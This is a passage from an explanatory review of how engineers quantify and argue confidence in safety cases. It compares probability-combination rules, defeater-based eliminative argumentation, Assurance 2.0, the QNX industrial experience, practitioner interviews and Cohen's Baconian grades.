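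Whichever rule she uses, she then multiplies the result by her confidence in the sideclaim. In the example with two hazards, the sideclaim is that the three regions are separate and complete. If she is 99% confident of this, her total falls from 90.5% to 89.6%.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all the rules to one set of three subclaims with confidence 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, leaving out the sideclaim:

| Rule | Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the parent claim |
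|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All needed, relation unknown | 0.55 |
| Product | All needed, independent | 0.612 |
| Chain of conditional probabilities (0.9, 0.89, 0.95) | Each builds on the ones before | 0.761 |
| Plain average | Separate regions of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average (weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Separate regions of unequal weight | 0.865 |
| Maximum | The strongest contains the others | 0.9 |
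| Product of doubts | Diverse and independent | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt shrinks from 0.45 at the top of the table to 0.003 at the bottom, a factor of 150, although every row starts from the same three figures. An author who wants to report high confidence therefore has a reason to describe subclaims as diverse. The assessor can't check that description by calculation and has to examine the sideclaim in which the author defends it. When it is unclear how the subclaims are related, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several rules and investigating further if the answer changes much.

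### Why the logic needs every subclaim and the confidence rule does not

The product of doubts is the usual formula for the probability that at least one of several things is true. But in the logical check, the assessor accepts a parent claim only if all its subclaims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge in a footnote how far this departs from the standard way of combining logic and probability.

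They argue in defence that the assessor is answering two different questions. She first decides whether to accept the parent claim, and a subclaim she judges false would be a reason not to. Once she has accepted it, she asks how strongly to believe it. Each subclaim removes some of the scenarios in which the parent claim would be false, and the total removed is the union of the shapes on the rectangle.

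This works for testing and static analysis. Either one, if correct, would be enough to rule out unreachable code, so the program can contain such code only if both are wrong. Requiring both subclaims to pass the logical check makes the case stricter without invalidating the arithmetic.

Hazards are different, because controlling one does nothing about another. Suppose the figures of 90%, 95% and 80% are the probabilities that the maker has fully dealt with each region of risk. The system is safe only if the maker has dealt with all three, so the probability that it is safe cannot be higher than 80%, the lowest figure. The sum of doubts is 35%, so the probability could be as low as 65%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is above that range. If there are two equally weighted hazards, one certainly under control and the other certainly not, the average is 50% even though the system is certainly unsafe.

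The weighted average makes sense if 90% means that the work on the first hazard has removed 90% of the scenarios in which that hazard makes the system unsafe, and the other figures are read the same way. The 90.5% is then the share of all concerns removed so far. That is a fair measure of progress, but Bloomfield and Rushby define confidence as the probability that the claim is true, which can be different. The average is also a probability when exactly one region will apply, as with a claim about an aircraft's next flight, which will be either by day or by night.

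An assessor should therefore find out what an expert meant by 90% before she averages it with other figures. The logical check would catch the extreme case, since nobody could accept that an uncontrolled hazard is under control, but not the case with 90%, 95% and 80%, where assessors might well accept all three subclaims.

### When the sideclaim fails

Because of the multiplication by the sideclaim, adding evidence can oddly lower the calculated confidence. With testing and static analysis, the sideclaim is that the two checks are adequately diverse and independent. If the assessor is 90% confident in that, her total falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is below the 95% that testing gave on its own. Bloomfield and Rushby take the fall as a sign that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But deleting the static analysis, and with it the sideclaim about diversity,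 would raise the calculated confidence.

This happens because multiplying treats the parent claim as false whenever the sideclaim is false. Yet if the two checks turn out to overlap, the engineers have still done their testing, and it still supports 95% confidence. Counting that possibility gives

0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905

or about 99%. The figure of 89.5% is thus a safe lower limit, and a reader who took it for a best estimate would be misled.

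In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) object to treating sideclaims and subclaims alike. They argue that if a sideclaim fails, the assessor cannot draw any conclusion from that step, and the parent claim could be true or false. They therefore let a claim be true, false or uncertain. If the sideclaim is true, the parent claim takes the value of the argument beneath it. Otherwise, the parent claim is uncertain.

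Hafver and colleagues also show how to turn this into probabilities, using 0.5 for complete ignorance. If A is the probability from the subclaims and B is confidence in the sideclaim, confidence in the parent is

A × B + 0.5 × (1 − B)

The formula gives 94.6% for testing and static analysis together, close to the figure for testing alone. They advise against using it, because readers may take a number to be more precise than anyone's knowledge supports. They had not yet tried their three-valued method on real cases.

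### A passed test with an unreliable oracle

When subclaims depend on one another in ways that none of the four relations captures, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a belief network of the kind Littlewood and Wright used. Their example is a test whose oracle may be wrong.

In the model, the specification is 99% likely to be correct, and engineers derive both the system and the test oracle from it. Before any test, the system is 98.5% likely to be correct. A correct system passes 98.5% of the time, and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. A pass is about three times as likely from a correct system as from an incorrect one, so it raises confidence only from 98.5% to 99.5%. Most failures are false alarms, because a system that fails the test is still 59% likely to be correct.

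Part of the problem is the oracle, which engineers cannot easily check directly. They can check whether the specification is clear enough to test against, and Bloomfield and Rushby add that check to the model. If the engineers go ahead only when they are highly confident that the specification is clear enough, an incorrect system passes 13% of the time, and a correct system is about seven and a half times as likely to pass as an incorrect one. Confidence that the system is correct rises to 99.85% after a pass, and a system that fails is now only 36% likely to be correct.

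Bloomfield and Rushby say they chose the inputs arbitrarily. The printed inputs cannot produce the 33%, because they let an incorrect system pass at most 30% of the time. The example still illustrates that a project might gain more from improving its specification than from running more tests. Drawing the network takes judgement. Software cannot produce it from the usual diagram of an argument, because that diagram does not record how the subclaims depend on one another.

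### Counterexamples to nine of twelve methods

Many other researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway's 2016 study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods from 15 papers. Five used belief networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one used weighted averages.

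Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave part of her belief uncommitted. She might put 0.6 on "safe", 0.1 on "unsafe" and 0.3 on "could be either". Her belief that the system is safe is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is one minus her belief that it is unsafe, is 0.9. The theory's attraction is that it can distinguish mixed evidence from hardly any evidence, which a single probability cannot do. Subjective logic, a related approach, records belief, disbelief and uncertainty as three numbers that add up to one. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods suit the weighing of evidence but are poorly suited to the reasoning built on it, and they take the large number of competing combination rules as a sign that nobody has settled the details. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes rules for carrying subjective-logic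 opinions through a whole argument, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the approach to updating confidence while a system is running.

For each of the 12 methods, Graydon and Holloway looked for evidence offered by its proposers and tried to reproduce the proposers' worked example. They then altered the example to see whether the method would give an implausible answer. They kept the proposers' weights and rules so nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the method. They found counterexamples for nine methods. The other three had no worked example they could use.

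#### One weak subclaim among many

A method by Ayoub and colleagues averages support over hazards. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 well-controlled hazards, and the claim that the system was safe scored 0.801 for support. They then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into the theorem prover for one hazard, which made the proof worthless. The score fell only to 0.765, and the case still passed. It also passed, with a score of 0.777, when they supposed instead that operating records showed a hazard occurring far more often than its limit allowed.

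Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their rules are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim. With 19 equally weighted subclaims at 95% and one at 5%, the average is still 90.5%. They say this cannot happen in Assurance 2.0, because the assessor would already have rejected the weak subclaim when checking the logic.

This reply depends entirely on the soundness check, which has only two outcomes. The check will surely reject a subclaim at 5%, but it might pass one at 60% if the assessors found it plausible enough to call true. The average would then be 93%, barely below the 95% they would get if all 20 subclaims were strong. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the numbers help to expose subclaims that are only weakly true, but this works only if somebody reads the figure for every subclaim, since the figure for the top claim will not reveal a weak one. The two older rules are better for detecting weak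 subclaims, because a single one lowers their result sharply, and Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend them for that purpose.

The same sensitivity makes those rules unsuitable as the main measure. Graydon and Holloway applied a method by Cyra and Górski that multiplies beliefs to a case with 20 hazards. They entered certainty that the maker had controlled four hazards, very high confidence about 13, and high confidence about the other three, but the method gave very low confidence that the system was safe. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this objection and cite such results as their reason for giving up the product as a general rule.

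#### Splitting a subclaim

Engineers can describe one dangerous state as a single hazard or as several narrower ones. Graydon and Holloway showed how much this choice can affect the results of Yamamoto's method, which scores claims from −2 to 2. A system with nine well-controlled hazards and one poorly controlled hazard scored 1.85, or "strongly satisfied". When they described the nine as one hazard, the score fell to 1.25, or "satisfied", although the system and the evidence were the same.

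Bloomfield and Rushby give a version using their own averaging rule. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. Replacing the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because an argument normally divides in a natural way and because confidence in the pieces would change too. For example, if engineers split a test campaign into ten parts, each part would justify less confidence than the whole.

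That is true of test campaigns but not of hazards. Anyone who is 95% confident that the maker has controlled a broad hazard must be at least 95% confident about each narrower hazard inside it, so confidence in the pieces cannot fall. The soundness check does not help either, because both versions can be sound. Bloomfield and Rushby's own weighted rule offers a better answer. If the pieces share the original subclaim's weight, the result stays at 72.5% no matter how many pieces there are. The problem is giving every subclaim equal weight, as the proposers did in every example over hazards for which Graydon and Holloway found weights.

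#### An almost worthless hazard list

A method by Zhao and colleagues produced the strangest result. Their example argues that a system is safe because its makers have eliminated the hazards on a list. With 99.9% confidence that the list was complete, the method gave 90.0% confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway then cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, and confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. (Bloomfield and Rushby give the lower input as 0.01% when they discuss the example.)

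Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the assessor would reject an argument with such a sideclaim as unsound. They add that if she went ahead anyway, their method would multiply the confidence from the subclaims by the confidence in the list, which gives a very different figure. With 90% confidence from the subclaims, the result is 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, 76.5% when it is 85%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%.

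The multiplication doesn't depend on the soundness check, which makes this their strongest reply. But taken literally, its lowest figure, 0.009% confidence in safety, means that the system is almost certainly dangerous, when the assessor has learned only that the hazard list is useless. The formula that Hafver and colleagues describe would give 50%. Either figure would stop her from approving the system on this argument, but 50% describes her ignorance better.

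### Nobody had shown that the numbers were right

Beyond the counterexamples, Graydon and Holloway's more basic complaint was that most proposers had offered only an example with a plausible answer, and that only two of the 12 methods had been tested with people.

Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge short arguments and compared their answers with the method's. The two typically differed by about one step on a verbal scale with grades such as "with high confidence" and "with very high confidence", which was about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging. But Cyra and Górski had used the same answers to set the method's formulas, so a fairly close match was to be expected, and the students might all have judged the arguments badly. The other test was a survey by Nair and colleagues, who presented their method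 to 21 safety experts. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight neither agreed nor disagreed, but the survey didn't measure whether it does.

Few of the proposers said how high the figure must be to put a system into service. Graydon and Holloway concluded that relying on these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy is unjustified without strong, direct evidence that the figures are trustworthy.

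Bloomfield and Rushby support the new method with derivations and worked examples, much as the earlier proposers did, so their replies do not answer this complaint. They acknowledge that practitioners are unenthusiastic, citing *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), which reported doubts that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number". According to Barrett and colleagues, only one of the 19 practitioners interviewed for that paper spoke well of quantitative methods, and that person had used belief networks.

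Graydon and Holloway suggested three studies that could settle the matter. Researchers could give several assessors the same argument and see whether their figures agree. They could ask different teams to write acceptable arguments for one system and see whether the figures stay close. They could also check whether systems with higher figures later have fewer accidents, if they could collect enough safety cases, which companies usually keep confidential.

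Until somebody does such work, the figures are safer for comparing arguments than for approving systems. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby attached little significance to the absolute values their earlier rules gave for higher claims. An assessor can take a rise from 80% to 90% as a sign that new evidence has strengthened a case, provided the rule and subclaims have not changed.

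## Building confidence by eliminating defeaters

Eliminative argumentation records which doubts engineers have removed instead of assigning probabilities to claims, so it needs no rule for combining probabilities. Goodenough and colleagues developed the method between 2012 and 2015, first calling it eliminative induction. They sort defeaters by the part of an argument each one attacks, to help engineers find doubts.

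### Three kinds of defeater

Their example is the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". It has a premise (Tweety is a bird), a conclusion (Tweety can fly), and an inference rule that people usually leave unstated (if something is a bird, it can fly). Each part can be wrong separately, as can each part of an argument based on a software test.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | A software test |
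|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | A block of code contains a gross error |
| Undermining | The evidence or premise | Tweety is a bat | The results come from another version of the program |
| Undercutting | The inference | Tweety is a bird, but still a juvenile | The program has blocks that nobody has identified |

If Tweety is a penguin, the conclusion that it can fly is false. The other two defeaters only remove the reason for believing the conclusion, which may still be true. If Tweety is a bat, for example, it can fly even though it isn't a bird.

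Goodenough and colleagues take rebutting and undercutting defeaters from the philosopher John Pollock, who described an undercutting defeater as one that attacks an inference without giving any reason to think its conclusion false. They credit Henry Prakken, who studies formal models of argument, with drawing attention to undermining defeaters. Much of this earlier theory is about choosing between rival conclusions, such as which of several suspects robbed a bank. An engineer writing a safety case instead starts with one claim and wants to know whether to believe it. Whether a defeater would make the claim false or only leave it unproved matters little to her, because she has to remove the doubt either way.

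### Mapping the doubts about a keypad

The main worked example is an invented argument about a medical device whose users type in its settings on a keypad. Goodenough and colleagues draw it as a confidence map, a diagram of claims, inference rules, evidence and defeaters. The claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Three rebutting defeaters challenge it:

- A user may press two keys at once by accident.
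- Different users may read the markings on the keys differently.
- One press may register twice, a fault known as key bounce.

The inference rule is that if the designers have dealt with every design error they identified, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. An undercutting defeater is that they may have overlooked a design error. Goodenough and colleagues recommend looking for further defeaters before deciding how to answer the ones already found.

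To remove the doubt about the markings, the engineers must support a new claim, that the markings are unambiguous. This claim would be in doubt if experts found an ambiguity when reviewing the design, or if users made mistakes because they misread a key. A design review found no ambiguities, and the logs of user trials contain no user errors.

The conventional safety case for the keypad stops there. The confidence map also records what could be wrong with the evidence, or with the conclusion the engineers draw from it.

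| Evidence | Remaining doubt | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The reviewers may not have seen the current design | Undermining | Removed |
| Design review | The review process may have been deficient | Undercutting | Removed |
| User logs | The logs may be inaccurate | Undermining | Removed |
| User logs | There may have been too few trials to expose every ambiguity | Undercutting | Removed |
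| User logs | The users may have been atypical | Undercutting | Unresolved |
| User logs | The conditions of use may have been atypical | Undercutting | Unresolved |

These six defeaters are more specific versions of two broader ones in this part of the map: that experts might reveal an ambiguity, and that users might. Counting all eight would count some doubts twice, so Goodenough and colleagues count only the defeaters at the lowest level. The engineers have removed four of the six, so confidence that the markings are unambiguous is 4|6.

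The engineers rely on judgement each time they declare a doubt removed. They answer the doubt about the review process by claiming that it followed accepted practice for such reviews, and they accept that claim without further evidence. Goodenough and colleagues treat the other three doubts as removed without explaining how. This is harmless in an invented example, but an assessor of a real device would need to see the reasons.

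Both unresolved doubts are about whether the trials resembled real use, and failure-free testing also depends on the assumption that they did. The map gives no probability for these doubts, but it shows the engineers that they next need to find representative users and observe them in realistic conditions.

Goodenough and colleagues focus on the doubts that remain and describe the total number of defeaters as "not so interesting". An assessor who hears only "4|6" does not know whether the two unresolved doubts are trivial or serious. If she reads them, she can decide whether they deserve more work.

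Sometimes engineers find that a defeater is true. Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a system that occasionally fails at low temperatures. The makers can repair the system or narrow the claim to say that it works reliably unless it is used below freezing.

### What a passed test is worth

In eliminative argumentation, a successful test adds confidence only if it removes a doubt someone can name. In the earlier example of a program with four blocks of code, one test ran three blocks and so removed three of the four doubts about gross errors. Goodenough and colleagues then add four more doubts.

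One doubt is that the inference might be unsound because a block could run successfully and still contain a gross error. The definition of a gross error rules this out, since any run through such an error fails. The other three doubts are that the test's oracle may be wrong, the results may belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken. The test cannot rule these out, so the engineers have removed only four of the eight doubts, and the score is 4|8.

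Repeating the same test would add nothing, because a gross error in those three blocks would have shown up the first time. The probability that the program has no gross errors would also stay at 0.999. The two methods give different results when a fault causes only occasional failures, because further tests can then keep raising the probability.

Goodenough and colleagues handle this case by including a statistical test in the map. Suppose the claim is that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below some value. A defeater might be "More than one failure has been observed in 15,000 tests", and 15,000 successful tests eliminate it. They say 30,000 successful tests would not increase confidence further, because the first 15,000 already eliminated the defeater.

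They do not say which pfd the 15,000 tests are meant to support. By the calculation that gave 4,603 demands earlier, 15,000 successes give 99% statistical confidence that the pfd is below about 0.0003. With 30,000 successes, confidence in the same limit rises to 99.99%. The map does not change unless the engineer writes a stricter claim, such as a pfd below 0.00015, with a matching new defeater.

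A probability can also appear in the claim at the top of the map. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people want to know how likely a system is to be safe, and they suggest rewording the claim as "The system is safe with 99.99% probability". Engineers then look for reasons to doubt that claim. They can use statistics to settle whether there were enough tests, and they record other doubts on the map, such as whether the oracle missed failures.

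### When to stop looking for doubts

Every answer to a doubt can raise another. If the keypad review followed accepted practice, someone can ask whether that practice is any good. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that most people find this disturbing when they first meet the method. Their rule is to stop when a claim or defeater is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible, and more work would not increase confidence.

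One objection is that every safety case is open to revision when new information appears. Proponents of confidence maps reply that engineers always have to decide at some point that they have dealt with enough doubts, and that a map makes this decision explicit so that others can review it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a conventional safety case avoids the problem. It is less helpful to an engineer who has to decide when to stop, because two competent people may disagree about which doubts are credible, and the rule gives no way to decide who is right.

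Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, concede that when engineers list doubts, they have to ask whether they have found them all instead of whether the subclaims fully support the claim. The engineers therefore need a further argument that their list is good enough, for example that experienced people searched for doubts with a systematic method. Some doubt about the list will remain, and Diemert and colleagues want engineers to report it as a risk.

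### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 also relies on defeaters, but uses them to challenge a main argument that is positive and sets out why the system is safe. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that an assessor can attach a defeater, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the argument. Until somebody settles the defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on that one, up to the top of the case.

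If an investigation confirms a defeater, the safety case's authors must revise the argument, and perhaps the system too. If they refute the defeater, which they can do by attacking it with a second defeater, the original argument stands.

Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a newly installed electric light. They argue that the light is in order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are, with the sideclaim that nothing else needs checking. A defeater to the sideclaim is that all three parts might work today but fail soon. Bloomfield and colleagues answer this doubt for the bulb with a second defeater, that the bulb is a long-life LED. They have not yet investigated the switch or the wiring, so the first defeater is unsettled and the top claim remains unsupported. They would then expand the case to cover how long the light will last.

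A safety case is finished when it is indefeasible, but its authors do not have to remove every doubt. *Assurance 2.0* allows them to leave some doubts in place if they have examined and accepted them. Bloomfield and colleagues call these residual risks and require a written justification that each is tolerable, given how likely it is and how much harm it could do. A doubt that nobody has considered can still undermine the case, so the authors have to search widely for defeaters.

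These rules would give a different result from 4|6 for the keypad. With two defeaters unresolved, the claim that the markings are unambiguous would be unsupported, even though four doubts had been removed. The engineers could instead accept the two remaining defeaters as residual risks. The rules would then treat both defeaters as false and the claim as true. An assessor could not tell from that result alone whether the engineers had removed all six doubts or accepted some as risks. She would have to read the justifications for the accepted risks.

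The two methods also differ on whether refuting a defeater adds confidence. For Goodenough and colleagues, each refutation does. In Assurance 2.0, refuting a defeater returns the argument to the state it was in before anyone raised the doubt. The refuted defeater can stay in the case as commentary, which helps later readers with the same doubt, but it plays no further part in the logic.

### Starting from the claim that the system is unsafe

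Bloomfield and colleagues compare their approach with a wholly negative argument, which is how they interpret eliminative argumentation. The person making such an argument starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason for believing it. If this succeeds, the system is "not unsafe", which in ordinary logic is the same as safe. Their software allows this style, and they find no difference in meaning between positive and negative arguments.

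Any difference between the two kinds of argument lies in how people behave when they write or read them. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is, which is known as confirmation bias. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that arguing that the system is unsafe can help counter this, and that some people find such arguments more persuasive. They still prefer a positive argument with defeaters as challenges. They also report disagreement over whether evaluators should see the defeaters. One colleague told them that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", but evaluators may want to know which objections the developers considered.

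A negative argument also needs a complete list of possible faults. A light is faulty if the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty, so someone arguing that the light works must refute all three possibilities. Even then, under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues set out for such a step, the claim "the light is faulty" would count as unsupported, not as false. This is reasonable, because the light might have a fault that nobody listed. To conclude that the light works, they would also need to show that the list covers every possible fault, and the sideclaim in the positive argument requires the same thing.

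### More than twenty missed problems at BlackBerry QNX

BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, has tried both a numerical method and an eliminative one on the same product. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes the change from inside the company. Between 2010 and 2016, QNX prepared six safety cases, each presenting its argument both as a conventional diagram for outside auditors and as a Bayesian belief network meant to convince the company's own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors.

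For its 2018 certification, QNX added defeaters to the diagram and no longer needed the belief network. The engineers found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. They fixed some immediately, but others needed changes to the company's processes, and QNX sent the certification body thirteen requests for time to make those changes.

One of the problems involved static analysis, an automatic check of the code. Programmers had to publish its results when they submitted a code change for review. When the safety engineers had asked whether people followed this rule, the programmers had said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this. In 2018 the engineers instead asked whether anyone could think of a time when people had not followed it. Some programmers answered that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, the new version did not always come with new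 results. They had worried about this for some time but had not had a good opportunity to mention it.

The engineers also questioned their fault injection testing, in which they deliberately introduced errors to see how the system handled them. They could not rule out that these errors differed from the random errors that occur in use, so they began making the tests more realistic.

Hobbs attributes the discoveries to the change of question, and the static analysis example makes that plausible. But the account comes from one company and has no comparison group. A seventh review by any method might have found some of the problems. Hobbs notes that ordinary audits could have found every problem he describes, although none had.

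QNX remained interested in numbers. Hobbs warns that rough guesses such as "about 60%" can produce an overall confidence of 78.73662772635%, which is misleadingly precise. But without numbers, engineers have a harder time testing how much a conclusion depends on each piece of evidence. In 2019, the company was still exploring how to express confidence in individual pieces of evidence and the relative weight of different subarguments.

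### Evidence that reduces a doubt without removing it

Much engineering evidence makes a doubt less serious without eliminating it. Diemert and colleagues therefore use "resolving" a doubt to mean reducing it to an acceptable level. They grade confidence in each resolution as unknown, low, moderate or high, and record in the map which combinations of evidence justify each grade.

For example, one doubt may be that a sorting routine contains a defect. Code inspection and successful tests together give moderate confidence that this doubt is resolved, because neither can prove that the routine has no defects. Adding a formal proof would raise confidence to high. If the proof is not ready, the map records moderate confidence and shows what would improve it.

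A longer example comes from air traffic control, where two aircraft in the same airspace may be using the same identification code. The software could then display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The engineers claim that they can detect duplicate codes in time, based partly on simulations. One doubt is that the simulations may not cover enough operating conditions. Basing them on real operations gives only low confidence that this doubt is resolved. An analysis showing that they cover the known hazardous scenarios would give high confidence, but nobody has done it yet. Low confidence at this step limits confidence in the claims that depend on it, so the engineers cannot claim high confidence that they have dealt with duplicate codes on arriving aircraft.

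These grades let an engineer use a safety case as a plan while she is still collecting evidence. But once doubts can be partly resolved, she needs a rule for combining the grades, a difficulty that eliminative argumentation had avoided. Diemert and colleagues say that formalising this still needs research. Their air traffic example draws on experience with a real safety case in Canada, but they use it to illustrate the method, not to test whether the grades are accurate.

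### What 19 practitioners reported

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* is based on interviews with 19 people who had worked on real safety or assurance cases in industries including cars, aviation, defence and rail. They had an average of 16 years of experience in assurance. One interviewer asked them all the same questions and could follow up on their answers. Two analysts then labelled the transcripts independently and met to discuss their disagreements.

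All 19 had relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, but only two had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively. Some did not trust the results, and others expected trouble defending a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Another objection was the work involved. One belief network method needs two numbers for each item in the argument, or about 1,000 judgements for an industrial case with 500 items.

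Few of these critics were speaking from experience. Eleven of the 13 knew about numerical methods but had never applied one to a real system. Of the two who had, the belief network user spoke well of them and the other gave no clear opinion. The interviews are therefore good evidence that numerical methods put engineers off, but weak evidence about how well the methods work.

Participants generally found defeaters valuable but reported three difficulties. They had no clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, whereas some established failure analysis methods have criteria for completion. They were unsure whether to leave resolved defeaters in the finished case, where readers unfamiliar with the method might treat them as grounds for criticism. They also found that an author can reword many ordinary claims as defeaters, which could make a case look more thoroughly challenged than it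 is.

The researchers recruited participants mainly through their professional networks, and they warn that the sample may not represent the wider profession. Diemert led both this study and the work on incremental assurance, so his contacts may be more familiar with defeaters than most engineers are.

Only six participants had used the results of any confidence assessment to support a decision to put a system into service. Fourteen had used them to communicate with managers and other interested parties. Nine asked how to know whether a confidence assessment is itself right. They worried about subjective inputs and unproven calculations in numerical methods, and about the list of defeaters being incomplete.

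## What a count of eliminated defeaters measures

An assessor may want to compare the keypad's 4|6 with another device's score or with a pass mark. Whether she can do either depends on what the two numbers mean. Goodenough and colleagues took the notation from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1923–2006), who had considered using a count but instead used the notation to rank hypotheses by the severity of the tests they had passed.

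### Bacon's objection to counting favourable instances

In 1620 Francis Bacon criticised "the induction that proceeds by simply listing positive instances" for reaching conclusions from too few facts. If a maker runs a pump successfully a thousand times in one warm laboratory, all thousand positive instances come from the same circumstances.

In Bacon's own method, as Graydon describes it, a scientist fills in three tables. For heat, the first table lists cases where it occurs, such as the sun's rays and lightning. The second lists cases that closely resemble those but lack heat, and the third compares cases with more and less of it. The scientist then looks for something that is always present with heat, always absent without it, and increases and decreases with it. A single counterexample is enough to reject a candidate, and a candidate gains support as it holds in more relevant circumstances.

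Bacon meant to establish degrees of certainty but never published a way to grade them. Cohen developed one from 1970 onwards. His *Some Historical Remarks on the Baconian Conception of Probability* (1980) disputes Ian Hacking's claim that Bacon had "no concern with probability", but credits Bacon with only the beginnings of Cohen's system. So when Graydon objects that engineers have changed the meaning of Baconian probability, he is defending a modern definition.

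### Testing whether bees see colours

Cohen's method of relevant variables starts from a list of circumstances, each of which can falsify at least one generalisation in a field of research. Judging from experience, researchers put the most damaging circumstances first.

His example is Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees came back to it. Returning bees might have recognised the colour, but they might also have recognised the food's shape or smell, so he varied those too.

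An invented list of four tests shows how the grades work:

| Test | What the experimenter varies | Grade after passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond ordinary conditions | 1 out of 4 |
| 2 | Shape | 2 out of 4 |
| 3 | Shape and odour | 3 out of 4 |
| 4 | Shape, odour and position | 4 out of 4 |

Each test includes the variations in the tests before it, and the grade is the number of the last test passed. A higher grade always means better support, because a hypothesis that has passed test 3 has passed everything in test 2 and further variations as well. Including the earlier variations also exposes faults that appear only in combination. For example, bees might cope with a new shape or a new smell but get lost when both change.

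Repeating test 2 a thousand times would leave the grade at 2 out of 4, because the repetitions provide no evidence about odour. A repetition can lower the grade if it reveals that an earlier success was a mistake, but only a test in a new kind of circumstance can raise it.

Cohen made the same distinction for statistical claims. Researchers can raise statistical confidence in an estimate by spending more time and money on a larger sample. The estimate gets a higher grade only if it holds when they vary the relevant circumstances, which more time and money cannot guarantee.

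Suppose a reactor protection system handles 4,603 demands without a failure, all of them at one temperature. The engineers then have 99% statistical confidence that its probability of failure on demand is below 0.001 at that temperature. Another 4,603 such demands would raise that confidence, but the engineers would learn nothing about other temperatures. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's calculation, no number of tests could remove this kind of doubt about assumptions.

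### Cohen's rules for grades

Cohen thought of a probability as a degree of provability, meaning how far the evidence goes towards proving a claim. Levi (2008), in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, a memoir of his fellow philosopher, sets out how the resulting rules differ from ordinary ones:

| | Pascalian probability | Cohen's Baconian grade |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | The two probabilities add up to 1 | If one has a positive grade, the other has zero |
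| Zero | The claim is certainly false | Nothing yet supports the claim |
| Two claims together | The probability of one, times the probability of the other given the first | The lower of the two grades |

A claim and its negation can both have a grade of zero. Before anyone has tested a pump, there is no evidence that it is safe or that it is unsafe. Pascalian probabilities for the two claims must add up to 1, so an assessor who has no evidence still has to divide her belief between them.

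Two claims asserted together get the lower of their two grades, because the tests build on one another. Suppose one generalisation has passed four tests, while another passed two and failed the third. The combined claim also fails the third test, so its grade is 2. This rule applies only when the claims are of the same kind and face the same list of tests, because otherwise their grades cannot be compared.

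This rule avoids the steep fall in confidence that the product rule caused in the argument with 256 items at 99% each. Under Cohen's rule, if 256 comparable claims each have a grade of 3 out of 4, the claims taken together also have a grade of 3 out of 4. But if each claim had an independent 1% chance of being false, there would be about a 92% chance that at least one was false. Cohen's grade does not reflect how this risk grows with the number of claims, because it ranks claims by how severely people have tested them.

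Cohen's rules also offer an answer to the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability that high, and everything that follows from those claims, must conclude that no ticket will win. For Cohen, the claim that a given ticket will lose has a grade of zero, and so does the claim that it will win. The sensible course is to suspend judgement about each ticket.

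A safety assessor often can't suspend judgement. Someone deciding whether to pay a pound for a ticket needs to know that it has one chance in a thousand of winning, and a regulator licensing a reactor needs to know roughly how often its protection system will fail. Cohen accepted that ordinary probability is right for some questions. His grades suit questions about how thoroughly people have tested a generalisation.

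### A witness and three links in a chain

Cohen's grades apply to single inferences, but a safety case contains many inferences in a chain. David Schum, a scholar of evidence whose work Graydon quotes at length, extended the grades to chains with the example of a witness who testifies that an event happened. To believe in the event on her word, a listener has to take three steps:

- Veracity: she believes what she said.
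- Objectivity: her belief matches what her senses told her.
- Observational sensitivity: her senses recorded the event correctly.

Each step rests on a generalisation that does not hold for every witness, such as that people report events they believe happened. The listener tests whether it holds for a particular witness by asking a list of questions in order of importance. If the witness does well on the first five of six questions about veracity, the listener can accept, at grade 5 out of 6, that she believes her story. The next step starts from that conclusion.

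Unanswered questions accumulate along the chain. The table gives invented grades for three witnesses who face the same ordered lists of questions.

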